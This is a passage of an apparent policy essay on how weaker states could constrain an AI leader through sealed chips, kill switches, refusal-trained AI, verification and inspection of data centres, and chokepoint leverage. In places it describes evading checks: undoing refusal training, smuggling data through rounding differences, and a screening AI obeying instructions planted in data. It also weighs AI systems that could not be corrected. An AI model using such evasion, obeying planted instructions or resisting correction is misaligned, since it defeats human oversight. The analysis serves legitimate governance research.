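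*AI Security Priorities* points out that even the best current systems rely on dozens of components, any of which could expose the weights if an attacker compromised it. It proposes "secure weight modules", devices built only to hold and use weights, with as few connections to the outside as possible.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a more ambitious proposal, known as FlexHEGs. The design would add a second processor to each AI chip to monitor the chip's use, and seal both in a tamper-resistant enclosure. The whole design would be public so that rival governments could inspect it. If someone tried to break in, the device could wipe its secrets or permanently disable the chip.

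Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, explain how this could improve a deposited copy. A leader could send a model to sealed devices in another country without being able to revoke it later. The recipient could use the model privately but not extract the weights or remove the safeguards. That would address much of the leader's worry about theft while still protecting the recipient from being cut off.

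Rivals would have to trust the devices, so Aarne and Petrie suggest that two blocs each make a monitoring processor. The device would lock if the two disagreed. Inspectors would also take devices apart at random. If they examined one in 1,000, they would have a 63% chance of finding at least one of 1,000 altered devices. But one altered device may be enough to leak a model, and these inspections would have a 0.1% chance of catching it. Other checks during production would improve those odds. Even so, sealed hardware is better suited to stopping large-scale cheating than to guaranteeing that nobody copies the weights.

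None of this is ready for use between rival states. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, says FlexHEGs still need research and development. He calls a system in which several governments must sign before a training run can start "speculative", because nobody has built a prototype. He cites estimates of 18 months to four years to develop such hardware and four more years for it to spread widely. If work began at the end of 2026, the hardware would be widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. A single project could fit its own data centres with the new chips sooner, but *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) predicts that older chips will keep running for years with few or no guarantees. A leader could run a stolen copy of the model on those. Weaker parties that want a split key before the 2030s would have to accept one that the leader can probably bypass.

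### Data centres on allied soil

Chips are much harder to copy than weights. Under the chip escrow that Patell and Guest discuss, the United States would house chips abroad and use them over the internet, and the host country could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its commitments. A cash deposit must eventually be returned, so a leader could wait to get its money back and then break its commitments. Chips can stay abroad indefinitely because the leader can keep using them.

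A host that seizes the chips may not get the model, because the leader could erase the weights remotely before the host's police reached the server rooms. But if the host already had a deposited copy, it could run the model on the seized chips. Weaker parties should therefore ask for both a deposited copy and data centres on their territory, since the copy is useless without chips and a host that seized only chips may need months to turn them into a service. This combination needs no new hardware, although it raises the leader's risk of theft.

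The leader can weaken the arrangement without breaking it by building more data centres at home. If it has 100 units of computing power, half of them abroad, and adds 100 units at home every year, the share abroad falls to 25% after one year and 17% after two. An agreement should therefore fix the share of computing power held abroad rather than the amount, and give the hosts a way to check how much the leader is building at home.

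A leader could also protect its foreign sites from the host's control by asking for its own guards, its own power station and a legal status like an embassy's. These requests all have ordinary commercial or security justifications, but each would make it harder for the host to get in or switch off the electricity. A host that wants leverage should refuse them, even if the company offers to pay for the power station.

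Finally, the leader could take its chips back by force. Patell and Guest point out that if the host were ready to destroy them at the first sign of aggression, the leader would have to attack the victim and the host at the same time, which is harder than attacking one. The host would also have to be willing to give the order to destroy the chips. Britain hesitated to withhold its uranium in 1947 because it relied on the Americans for money and defence.

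### Kill switches

A kill switch extends the threat to data centres inside the leader's borders. In Forethought's newsletter, Davidson suggests letting allies destroy American data centres if Washington cuts off their access to AI, an idea he credits to the AI Futures Project. He also mentions putting data centres somewhere easy to attack, such as in space.

If the switch needs a "stop" command from abroad, the leader can disable it by cutting the cable or removing the receiver. A safer design stops the chips unless they keep receiving permission. Ansari describes one by James Petrie, which places thousands of tiny security circuits throughout a chip, each controlling something the chip needs. Each circuit allows a limited amount of use, then shuts off its part of the chip unless a new cryptographic licence arrives. The leader cannot forge a licence, and blocking one would only lead the circuits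 to shut the chip down. With 10,000 of these circuits, the design would take up less than 1% of an H100.

Licences also have drawbacks. Month-long licences would let the leader's chips run for up to a month after its allies object, but with hour-long ones, a broken cable or an unresponsive government could shut down hospital systems. Ansari lists unresponsive signatories among the unsolved problems of joint control over training runs, and says off-switches inside chips still need research.

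The parties must also decide how many governments have to agree to a shutdown. Forethought gives all nine founders access but does not settle this. Suppose each government has a 1% chance per year of trying to use the switch wrongly, because of a false alarm, a hacker or a reckless leader, and that these events are independent.

| Governments that must agree | Chance of a wrongful shutdown in a year | Other founders the leader must win over to be safe |
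|---|---|---|
| One | 8.6% | All 8 |
| Two | 0.34% | 7 of 8 |
| Three | 0.008% | 6 of 8 |

If one government could act alone, there would be about a 60% chance of at least one wrongful shutdown in ten years. Requiring two governments to agree would remove most of that risk and make the leader's task only slightly easier. The real risk would be higher than the table shows, because the same forged evidence could fool several governments at once.

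Some proposals would take the decision away from governments. Patell and Guest consider a switch that automatically cuts the power to important military data centres when it detects an American first strike. The leader could not talk its allies out of using it, but an adversary might fake evidence of a strike to disable American defences. The United Nations sanctions on Iran worked in a partly similar way after the 2015 nuclear deal. If a party reported serious non-compliance, sanctions returned unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended. A similar chance to halt an automatic shutdown would limit the damage from mistakes but give the leader time to pressure whoever could halt it.

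A country could misuse a switch just by threatening to use it. Aarne and Petrie expect holders to use a veto over computing power as leverage, to make a leader slow down or share its technology. The same threat would work in a trade dispute or over a border claim. Forethought's switches cover all the project's data centres, so the United States would also have access to the switches for its allies' half. If it had secretly built replacements at home, it could shut everyone else down first.

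A switch can also start the crisis it is meant to prevent. If allies saw engineers disconnecting the switch, they might have only days to decide whether to use it before it stopped working. This is Powell's problem of a sudden shift in power. A switch that pauses a data centre would be safer than one that destroys it, because allies could use it in doubtful cases and restore power afterwards.

### AI built to refuse

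Locks and switches punish or slow a leader. Patell and Guest use the term "foreclosure guarantee" for something stronger, an action today that makes it very difficult or impossible for a country to dominate others later. One version is to build AI without the abilities needed for domination, such as designing new kinds of weapon. The other is to build AI that has those abilities but refuses to use them to dominate others, whoever gives the order.

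Leaving out the dangerous abilities is difficult because they may come with general skill in science and programming. Training models to refuse looks more practical, since companies already do this for some requests, but users keep finding ways around the refusals. The trainers would also have to decide what counts as subjugation. Invasion clearly counts, but cutting off a country's access to AI might harm it as much, and governments often describe strikes on another country's territory as defensive.

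Even a perfectly trained model would be hard to verify. Other countries would have to establish that every powerful system they knew about would refuse, and that the leader had no secret system that would obey. Testing a model once would not be enough. Patell and Guest note that anyone with the weights can cheaply undo the usual training for refusal, so a leader could show inspectors a model that refuses and retrain it after they leave. The guarantee therefore depends on control of the weights, and a leader that can get around a split key can probably remove a refusal too.

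An AI could also help with domination without receiving a forbidden order. It might invent a cheaper drone motor or a better way to track submarines, and soldiers could then use the invention without any AI. To prevent this, the AI would have to refuse a great deal of useful research.

Succession may be the hardest problem. AI systems help to build the next generation, so a model that refuses to attack anyone might still help to create one that will. Patell and Guest consider a rule that each system may help to build a successor only if the successor has the same guarantee and follows the same rule. Developers would then need the rule to survive many generations of training, when they cannot yet make one model refuse reliably. If each handover had a 95% chance of preserving the rule, it would have a 60% chance of surviving ten handovers. The rule would also prevent people from correcting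 an AI whose goals turned out to be wrong, and someone could use the same technique to lock in a dictator's wishes.

Davidson's version faces a stronger form of the same objection. An AI that could withstand any attempt by an American president to subjugate Canada would effectively control the American armed forces permanently. The United States could reasonably refuse, and Canada might not want it either, since nobody could overrule the AI if it had misunderstood its instructions. Davidson acknowledges that this might seem insane to Americans. He thinks people would realistically hand over control gradually, with no clear point at which they could no longer take it back.

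He also suggests smaller demands that weaker parties could make now. They could ask to see the specifications that describe how the US government's AI models should behave, and argue that military AI should obey international law. Patell and Guest propose writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into those specifications, with a public process for changing them and an audit whenever someone removes the rule. A determined president could still get around these measures, but more officials would have to take part, and some might object or warn the allies.

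Weaker parties also have to consider what they would give up to get such a guarantee. Aarne and Petrie distinguish guarantees that protect other countries' sovereignty from guarantees that keep the balance of power roughly as it is, for example by limiting computing power or sharing the best models. They expect leaders to prefer sovereignty guarantees, which would let the leaders keep most of the benefits of moving ahead. A weaker party that accepted this would be far behind by the time someone invented a weapon that the agreement didn't cover. It might do better to use its leverage earlier, to stop the gap from becoming so large.

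A compromise on refusal would leave the final decision with people, but not with the leader alone. The AI would refuse to help subjugate another country unless, say, six of the nine founders agreed to change the rule. Nobody would have to give an AI permanent power, and the founders could still correct a mistake. They would need a reliable way to stop the leader from retraining or replacing the model without them, and the hardware for that does not exist yet.

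## What inspection rights can and cannot secure

A leader could secretly break most of these arrangements. For example, it could train a successor to a locked model, add data centres at home, or retrain a model to do what it used to refuse. An inspection right is an agreed right to examine another party's data centres, chips or models, meant to reveal such a breach while others can still react.

An inspector has to establish where the AI chips are, what the declared data centres are computing, and whether the leader has any large undeclared data centres. Accurate logs from every declared site don't cover chips running elsewhere, and even a complete list of chips doesn't show whether they are being used to serve customers or to train a new model.

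### Counting the chips

New AI chips are fairly easy to count because few companies can make them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) explains that the chips depend on ASML's machines, on TSMC, which makes almost all the advanced processors, and on three makers of fast memory. Inspectors could register each new chip at the factory and follow it through testing and packaging to a known data centre.

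Chips already sold are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten use figures from the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Investigators could probably trace many of the rest, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. But Epoch had matched only 15% of the total to the data centres that house them.

Inspectors also have to make sure that registered chips are not moved. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a low-tech method that could start immediately, in which inspectors visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras. In a more advanced method, each chip replies to signals from servers around the world, and the delay in its replies shows roughly how far it is from each server. This method needs better-protected chips, because anyone who extracted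 a chip's secret key could send its replies from somewhere else.

### Looking for hidden data centres

Satellite images reliably reveal data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. These sites are recognisable by their cooling equipment, which is less distinctive at smaller sites.

| H100 chips at the site | Power | Cooling equipment | How it looks from above |
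|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chiller plants | Unusual for a building of its size |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Like a hospital or hotel |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Small outdoor units | Like any air-conditioned building |

The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single study, in which an image classifier found every data centre above that size and missed every one below it. Intelligence agencies may do better.

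Electricity records can also help identify data centres, because these draw nearly constant power while most commercial buildings use less at night. But cryptocurrency mines have the same pattern, and the United States has at least 137 of them. The inspector would also need the electricity company's cooperation, which satellite imaging does not require.

These methods work less well against a government that is trying to hide something. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out concealed sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though they think the larger ones would be difficult to hide. How much this matters depends on what the agreement forbids. The four proposed agreements that set a strict limit on training put it between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ operations. If each H100 performs 400 trillion useful operations per second, a hidden site with 100,000 of them would exceed the lowest limit in about seven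 hours and the highest in about nine and a half months. As training methods improve, developers will need less computing to train a model with a given ability, so inspectors will have to look for ever smaller sites. Developers may also be able to spread one training run over several small sites, which is one reason *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips over searching for buildings.

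A hidden site with 100,000 chips would hold only about 0.5% of the 20.2 million. If the leader has millions of registered chips, weaker parties probably have more to fear from how it uses those.

### Checking what declared sites compute

Ansari rates site visits as usable now, but they take a lot of labour and leave sites unmonitored between visits. A visitor to a server room can't see what the chips are computing.

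One way to tell whether machines are training a model or answering customers' questions is to measure how much they communicate. Machines training a model together constantly exchange corrections to its weights, while separate copies of a model answering questions don't need to communicate. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, tested this on four chips in two machines. Training sent about a gigabyte per second between the machines, roughly 100,000 times as much as answering questions did. A cap of one megabyte per second would therefore make large-scale training very slow without slowing ordinary use. They also tried a training method that communicates far less. It cut total traffic from over ten terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but its bursts were still at least 150 times the cap.

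This approach is cheap and reveals few secrets. But the test software ran on the inspected party's own machines, so that party could easily have faked the readings. The cap might also miss reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results, because most of that work is running the model. Nor can the cap distinguish a model helping a hospital from one planning an invasion.

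Inspectors can learn more by recomputing some of a data centre's work. The owner keeps a log of the work, and the inspector reruns a random sample on machines the inspector trusts. If the results match and the logged work accounts for nearly all the chips' time, little capacity remains for secret training. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, calculate that if 0.1% of the records are false, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of catching at least one, whatever the data centre's size.

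Small-scale cheating is harder to catch, as it is with random inspections of sealed chips. If only one record in a million is false, the same 3,200 checks have a 0.3% chance of finding a false one, so they would probably miss a few conversations about how to build a weapon.

A rerun may also differ slightly from the original because chips round their results, and the rounding depends on the order in which they add numbers. If inspectors tolerate small differences, a cheat can hide information in them. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that someone could smuggle 40 megabits per second out of a busy site with 200,000 chips this way, enough to extract a one-terabyte model in under three days. Owners could prevent most of this smuggling by recording exactly how the chips did each calculation.

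Training is harder to rerun because a single run can last for months. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) proposes dividing a run into blocks and recording the model's state at the start and end of each, so that a checker can repeat a few blocks instead of the whole run. This method relies on confidential computing, which a leader with physical access to the machines may be able to defeat.

Finally, inspectors can talk to people. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* predicts that interviews and whistleblower programmes will work well, and they can uncover things that no sensor measures, such as a plan to break the agreement next year. But they also depend on luck. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) describes how Iraq hid most of its biological weapons programme from inspectors after the 1991 Gulf War until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected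 over a family quarrel. A leader whose AI systems do most of the research will also have fewer employees who could report violations.

### When inspection reveals too much

Arms races are expensive, and inspection could in principle reassure each side that the other isn't cheating. Coe and Vaynman argue that governments rarely agree to it because inspectors have to see enough to deter cheating, but not so much that their own government gains an advantage in a conflict. Sometimes no level of inspection meets both conditions.

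Their model shows how much inspectors need to see. Leaving out the discount for time, the inspected side will comply if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds in one period, and τ is the chance that inspectors catch an effort that has not yet succeeded. S is what the two sides save by having a deal, G is what a cheater gains by succeeding rather than being punished, and k is the cost of the attempt. Suppose S is 10, G is 60 and k is 1. If a secret effort has a 10% chance of success per period, inspectors must catch at least 44% of the attempts that haven't yet succeeded. If faster research raises the chance of success to 15% and nothing else changes, they must catch at least 76%. So inspection must become more intrusive as AI progress speeds up, which makes the other condition harder to meet.

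Iraq shows what can happen when the two conditions conflict. By 1996 it had suspended its weapons programmes, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended, but it still obstructed inspectors. The sites they most wanted to see included Saddam's palaces and the office responsible for hiding weapons and protecting him. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took his refusals as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

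A leader in AI would have similar worries. Inspectors might copy its model weights, learn its training methods or work out where to bomb a data centre. It could refuse inspections for those reasons alone, so other countries could not tell from a refusal whether it was also cheating.

Coe and Vaynman expect the conflict to be milder when civilian companies own the sites and the country has a free press, because inspectors then learn fewer secrets that are useful in war. Most AI data centres belong to companies. As armed forces move more of their work into these centres, the leader will have more to hide, so weaker parties may find it easier to obtain inspection rights now than later.

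Better inspection methods can also help. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspecting Soviet missile sites anywhere, at any time, then realised it couldn't accept the same inspections itself. The two sides later agreed on a narrower system. At one missile factory, a sensor checked whether each departing missile was a banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. The system would have missed some violations, but it was good enough for the treaty that eliminated land-based intermediate-range missiles.

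### A sealed auditing computer

A sealed auditing computer would do a similar job for AI, by checking secret data and releasing only a verdict. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, describes one that would work roughly as follows:

1. Devices on the cables into and out of a data centre compute hashes of everything that passes. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the data changes but does not reveal the data.
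2. The inspecting country receives the hashes, and the owner keeps the data.
3. The inspecting country picks some hashes at random. The owner must put the matching data into a sealed room inside the data centre, and cannot alter it without changing the hash.
4. Computers belonging to the owner, the inspecting country and a third party each rerun the work and check it against the rules.
5. If all three agree, the verdict leaves through an optical splitter, a simple piece of glass that sends the same signal to both sides.

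The separate computers let rivals avoid trusting the same hardware, as do the paired processors that Aarne and Petrie suggest for sealed chips. Researchers on nuclear treaties have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides would accept, and have succeeded only with extremely simple devices. A neutral inspectorate would not remove the problem, because each side might suspect it of bias or fear that the other had infiltrated it, as the CIA infiltrated the inspectorate in Iraq.

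Cost is probably not the main obstacle. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya estimates that the upfront cost of devices at a data centre's boundary would be less than 0.01% of the cost of the site. Cankaya and colleagues think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months.

The unsolved problems are mostly about security. The hashes help only if the owner has no other way to send data out, such as radio or the power lines. The inspecting country's computer could leak secrets one bit at a time by deliberately disagreeing with the others. Monitoring training is harder than monitoring ordinary use because the machines exchange much more data during training. An AI system that screens the data for forbidden uses might obey instructions the owner planted in that data.

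False alarms may be the hardest problem politically. A failed check could mean cheating, a software error or a cosmic ray. Cheating becomes safe if inspectors accept every excuse, but the agreement will soon collapse if they treat every failed check as a breach. Cankaya wants the parties to agree beforehand on a series of progressively deeper investigations to establish whether the cause was error or malice, but nobody has worked out what that series should be.

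The design also assumes that each side can make its own trustworthy hardware, since Cankaya would have governments distrust any chip made abroad. Few middle powers could do this, so most would have to rely on an ally's computers.

A zero-knowledge proof would avoid the sealed room by letting the owner prove mathematically that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the data. These proofs are still slow. Cankaya cites a system that needed 803 seconds to prove that a model with 13 billion weights had processed about 2,000 tokens. *AViD Workshop 2026* reports rapid improvement over the past two years, and real-time proofs for leading models may become practical in the coming years.

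### Warning without control

Inspection gives other countries a warning, but even perfect inspection would not stop an AI leader from acting. The warning is useful only if those countries can still respond effectively.

Suppose a leader breaks an agreement, inspectors detect the breach after three months, and other countries need another six months to respond. Their response then takes effect nine months after the breach. If the leader needs 12 months to become too strong for any response to work, the other countries have three months to spare. If it needs only four, inspectors still detect the breach a month before that point, but the response comes five months too late.

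| Time to detect | Time to respond | Leader needs 12 months | Leader needs 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 6 months | 3 months to spare | 5 months late |
| None | 6 months | 6 months to spare | 2 months late |
| 3 months | 2 weeks | 8½ months to spare | 2 weeks to spare |

In the four-month case, even instant detection would fail because the response alone takes six months. Cutting the response to two weeks would work, even with slow detection. So a weaker party with reasonable inspections may gain more from preparing its response than from improving the inspections. It could pass the necessary laws in advance and agree with its allies on which findings would trigger which penalties. Research on inspection tends to leave this out, and Koopmanschap and Barten end their analysis at the detection of a violation.

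The response time has to include any weeks spent arguing over whether a failed check was a malfunction, and any delay before the response hurts the leader. A ban on chip sales can start overnight, but it doesn't affect the chips the leader already has. If the leader expels the inspectors, other countries know at once that something is wrong, but they still need six months to act.

Nobody will know in advance whether the leader needs four months or 12 to reach the danger point. If the two are equally likely, inspection followed by a response that takes six months protects the weaker party half the time. An intelligence explosion could also shorten the period from 12 months to four even if the leader kept every rule. An agreement can allow for this by limiting how close the leader may come to the danger point. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran did this by combining inspections with limits on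 uranium enrichment, which were meant to keep Iran at least a year from having enough material for a bomb.

A weaker party that gives up leverage in exchange for inspection can end up worse off than it would have been without a deal. If a country supplies the leader with chips for two years in return for access to the leader's data centres, and then discovers a breach, it faces a stronger leader than it would have otherwise. Coe and Vaynman seem to reach a contrary conclusion. In their model, a deal is worthwhile even when the response to cheating would be slow and ineffective, provided that inspection is perfect and reveals nothing else of military value. They reason that the inspecting side would be just as slow without a deal, so it loses nothing by trying one. That reasoning does not hold for a side that has to give up leverage to get the deal.

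### Starting early

Inspection that can't stop a leader might still make stronger agreements possible later. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, 2025) argues that research and policy work now can lower the cost of later inspections and ease worries about security. Its main finding is that governments could check rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also concludes that many agreements could be checked soon, but only with a lot of physical access, since most of the technical methods need years of development.

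The Cold War offers some support. According to Coe and Vaynman, talks on freezing American and Soviet missile numbers failed in 1964, but similar talks later succeeded because satellites had made the missiles easier to count. The missile-factory sensor came before a treaty too, although by then Soviet leaders had also decided that their generals were exaggerating the danger of inspections.

Early inspections would show how often honest data centres fail a check, which inspectors need to know before they can accuse anyone. They would also give inspectors practice in a field that changes quickly. AMC Insights (2026) points out that the inspection rules for chemical weapons have largely held up since 1997, while AI capabilities change every six to 24 months.

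A leader may offer inspections because it gives up little by allowing them, and weaker parties risk accepting them in place of terms that would restrain it. A chip registry may be the best place to start, because it reveals few secrets and every year of unrecorded sales makes it harder to complete. Much of the supply chain is also outside the United States, so Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands could, without American permission, begin recording what their companies sell, though they would still need American consent to check where the chips went after delivery.

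## Who has leverage, and whether they can use it together

Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands could start a chip registry without American permission because their companies make things that American AI companies can't easily get elsewhere. The case for demanding shared control assumes that countries in this position could win much larger concessions. The Netherlands probably has the strongest chokepoint of any middle power apart from Taiwan, and a recent dispute with Washington shows how much leverage that gave it.

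### Dutch lithography machines

ASML makes machines that project circuit patterns onto silicon. No other company makes the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines used for the most advanced chips, and only Nikon competes with ASML in the previous generation, called immersion machines. From 2022 to 2024 the United States pressed the Dutch government to stop ASML selling the better immersion machines to China. In *Challenges to Chokepoints*, Dylan used interviews with former senior officials from both governments to find out how much ASML had strengthened the Dutch position.

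ASML seems to have given the Dutch a little leverage. In October 2022 the United States restricted its own toolmakers first, which an American official publicly called a "down payment" on Dutch cooperation. After the Dutch agreed to controls in January 2023, they issued licences that let ASML keep shipping to China for about another year. China's share of ASML's sales rose from 14% in 2022 to 29% in 2023.

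But Washington got most of what it wanted. The Dutch revoked licences for the better machines in January 2024, after American complaints. By then Washington had also claimed the right to license some less advanced ASML machines itself if they contained any American parts. It could also have used an even broader rule covering goods made abroad with American technology. The former American officials said they held back mainly because they valued their alliances, and none mentioned fear of Dutch retaliation.

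They had little to fear because ASML depends on the United States. The light source in an EUV machine comes from San Diego, and the machine runs on chips that American companies designed. If the Dutch stopped deliveries, Washington could cut off those parts and then apply pressure through finance or defence. A Dutch embargo would also hit Taiwan and South Korea first, because most of the factories that use EUV machines are there. The Dutch could deprive American AI companies of chips only by withholding machines from those two countries.

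Dylan concludes that a chokepoint gives a country leverage only if the leader can't easily replace the product, cutting off supply would hurt the leader more than the country itself, and the country can survive retaliation for long enough. ASML is extremely hard to replace, but the Netherlands would probably suffer more than the United States from a confrontation and might not be able to withstand one for long.

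The Dutch never threatened an embargo, though, and were only trying to keep selling machines. So the dispute shows that a chokepoint gives its owner little leverage when nobody expects the owner to use it. It is weaker evidence of how Washington would respond to a real embargo during a desperate shortage of chips.

### Taiwanese processors, Korean memory and Japanese materials

Taiwan could do the most damage because of TSMC's near-monopoly on advanced processors. A halt in deliveries would soon stop American companies from expanding their data centres, though the chips they already own would keep working. But Taiwan would lose its best customers, and it relies on American weapons, and perhaps American forces, to deter a Chinese invasion. Washington could frighten Taipei without a new export rule by becoming vaguer about defending the island.

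Two of the three makers of fast memory for AI chips are South Korean. The third, Micron, is American and could supply part of what the Korean companies withheld. Japanese companies make most of the light-sensitive coatings that chip factories use, along with many of the wafers and much of the equipment. Factories keep some materials in stock, so a Japanese embargo would take longer to hurt than a halt in Taiwanese deliveries. South Korea and Japan both host American troops and sell a lot to the United States, which could respond with tariffs.

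Japan has also seen how a customer reacts to this kind of pressure. In 2019 it restricted exports of chipmaking chemicals to South Korea, and South Korea began to build up its own suppliers, as Liu (2026) recounts in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*. A threat can have the same effect as an embargo, because it tells the customer which supplier to replace first. (How quickly the leader could replace each of these suppliers is a separate question.)

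### China's rare earths

China also counts as a weaker party in this argument because it trails the United States in AI, and it has actually used its chokepoint, rare earths, a group of metals used in powerful magnets. It mines most of the world's supply and refines more than 90% of it, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). Since April 2025, China has required exporters to get a licence for each sale of seven of these metals, including two that are critical for the magnets in missiles and electric cars.

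On 30 September 2025 the US Commerce Department published a rule extending its export restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms on its blacklists. On 9 October China announced controls on five more rare earths, and on products made abroad with Chinese rare earths. The United States had long controlled foreign-made chips in the same way.

The two presidents met in South Korea on 30 October, and both governments then suspended their new measures for a year. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said Washington was suspending its rule "in return for" the Chinese suspension, Kharon reported. China also made other concessions, including dropping its investigations of American chip companies, according to Fortune (2025).

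The truce still holds, but on short extensions. On 9 November 2026 China extended its suspension by two months, to 10 January 2027, while the two sides negotiated a lasting trade deal, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) suspends the American rule until the same day. China has also suspended a separate ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States until 27 January, according to People's Daily Online's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). It never suspended the licence requirements it introduced in April 2025, so it can still slow exports of the seven metals.

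China made the United States shelve a major export rule within six weeks, which the Dutch never came close to doing. China could do this because its product is at least as hard to replace in the short run as the Dutch one, and because its government can endure a trade war and does not rely on American protection. But when China restricts exports, its companies lose sales and their customers have a reason to open refineries elsewhere.

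But China won only relief from a six-week-old rule. It gained no say over American AI, and the relief is easy to undo. When the original suspension began, the law firm Morrison Foerster noted in *United States and China Reach Trade Agreement* that the rule would return automatically unless the government acted again. The bureau can also change such rules without advance notice.

The truce has survived because China can bring back its own controls just as quickly. China can accept promises as long as it has leverage, like the German socialists in Acemoglu and Robinson's account.

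### Customers, money, electricity and people

Leicht explains why being a large customer protects a country less with AI than with ordinary software, though countries without a chokepoint often hope to rely on it. Another copy of a word processor costs almost nothing to supply, but every answer from an AI model uses chips that are in short supply. If a country refuses to buy, the company can sell the same computing power to someone else, while the country's own firms go without. A large market would give a country more leverage if chips became plentiful and AI companies had to compete for customers.

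Governments are big customers themselves. Public authorities in the EU spend about €2 trillion a year on purchases, or 13.6% of the bloc's GDP, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026). Most of that spending is unrelated to AI. Brookings wants governments to commit some of it to suppliers from middle powers, which would do more to create an alternative to American companies than to put pressure on them.

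Foreign capital gives even less leverage. Brookings reports that five American technology companies are expected to invest more than $700 billion in 2026. The EU hopes to raise about €30 billion ($35 billion) of public and private money for large AI data centres. If the EU had promised all of that to the American companies and then withdrawn it, the companies would have lost about 5% of one year's investment. Davidson proposes that middle powers invest far larger sums in AI companies once those companies are publicly traded, in return for guarantees of access. But an investor who wants to punish a company can usually only sell its shares to someone else.

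Electricity and sites for data centres are more promising sources of leverage because computing power is scarce. Leicht (2026) reports in *The Moonshot* that Anthropic pays its rival xAI $1.25 billion a month to rent a single cluster. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he estimated that a country able to deliver about a gigawatt of data centres within one to two years could probably secure the same commercial access as American customers. If the US government then tried to restrict that access, the AI company involved would have billions of dollars at stake and therefore a strong reason to lobby against the restriction.

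A country that hosts data centres has little leverage before they are built, as Britain found. Its technology deal with the United States was supposed to bring new ones. In December 2025 Washington brought food safety standards into the talks, and OpenAI later pulled back from its part of the project, citing energy prices and copyright rules. Von Thun expects that even after construction, American cloud companies will put their own government's wishes above European rules. The June cut-off supports his view for cases where the government gives a direct order. Lobbying may still work when officials are divided or have forgotten about allies.

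Skilled people are valuable, but a democratic government can't easily withhold them and can only try to hire them. Leicht puts the wage bill for a serious rival to the American companies at about $65 billion over four years. He also expects this source of knowledge to disappear as the companies keep their teams more separate and AI systems do more of the work. Britain might have had more to bargain with if Google had not bought the London company DeepMind in 2014, which Chatham House treats as a warning. One reader of Davidson's essay pointed out that DeepMind is still registered in Britain, so the government could in theory take it over. It would get the offices and perhaps some of the staff, but Google could keep the chips and the models.

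### Turning to China

A country that can buy from someone else has less to lose from a cut-off, even if it never threatens to leave. Brookings describes the best downloadable Chinese models as close to the frontier and very cheap. A European hospital that has already tested one could switch to it within days of losing an American model, if it had the chips to run it.

Davidson goes much further in Forethought's newsletter, proposing a threat to redirect chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Carrying it out could hurt the United States more than an embargo, because it would also help America's main rival. But the threat has two serious weaknesses. First, the Dutch would have to repeal their own export controls and defy the American ones, and Washington could then cut off the parts that ASML needs. Second, the countries with the most to redirect include Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, which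 also have the most to fear from a stronger China, so American officials might not believe they would do it.

The United States may also penalise smaller moves. In August 2026, Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter about Pax Silica, an American-led agreement on AI supply chains with 24 signatories. According to Brookings, the draft says that members cannot also join "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The immediate target was a new Chinese-led AI organisation, but the wording could also cover a group of middle powers with no ties to China. Reuters could not establish whether the department would send the letter.

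Relying on China would also be uncomfortable, because a country that moved its hospitals and factories to Chinese AI would depend on a government that has already restricted rare earth exports for political reasons. Davidson wants middle powers to have the option of switching mainly so that they never have to use it, but Washington will believe they might switch only if they prepare to, perhaps by keeping some Chinese systems running.

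### Why a coalition might split

Since most of these countries are too exposed to act alone, several writers want them to act together. The same chips require Dutch machines, Korean memory and Taiwanese factories, so in principle any one of the three could stop production. A coalition would therefore mainly protect its members from retaliation rather than make the threat larger, because Washington would find it harder to punish ten allies at once than to punish the Netherlands alone.

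That protection disappears if members leave. Suppose three countries jointly demand the right to inspect American data centres, and that this right would be worth 10 to each country. The United States will agree only if all three hold firm, because it thinks it could make two back down. It offers each country a separate deal, such as lower tariffs and guaranteed access to models. The deal is worth 12 to a country that leaves while the other two are holding firm, but only 4 once the group has split. Any country that holds firm after a split loses 3 from retaliation.

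| What the other two countries do | Result for a country that holds firm | Result for a country that takes a separate deal |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold firm | 10 | 12 |
| At least one takes a deal | −3 | 4 |

Each country does better by taking the deal, whatever it expects the others to do. If all three reason this way, they get 4 each instead of 10. The United States would be willing to offer the deal, since it means giving up 12 to one country rather than 10 to each of three.

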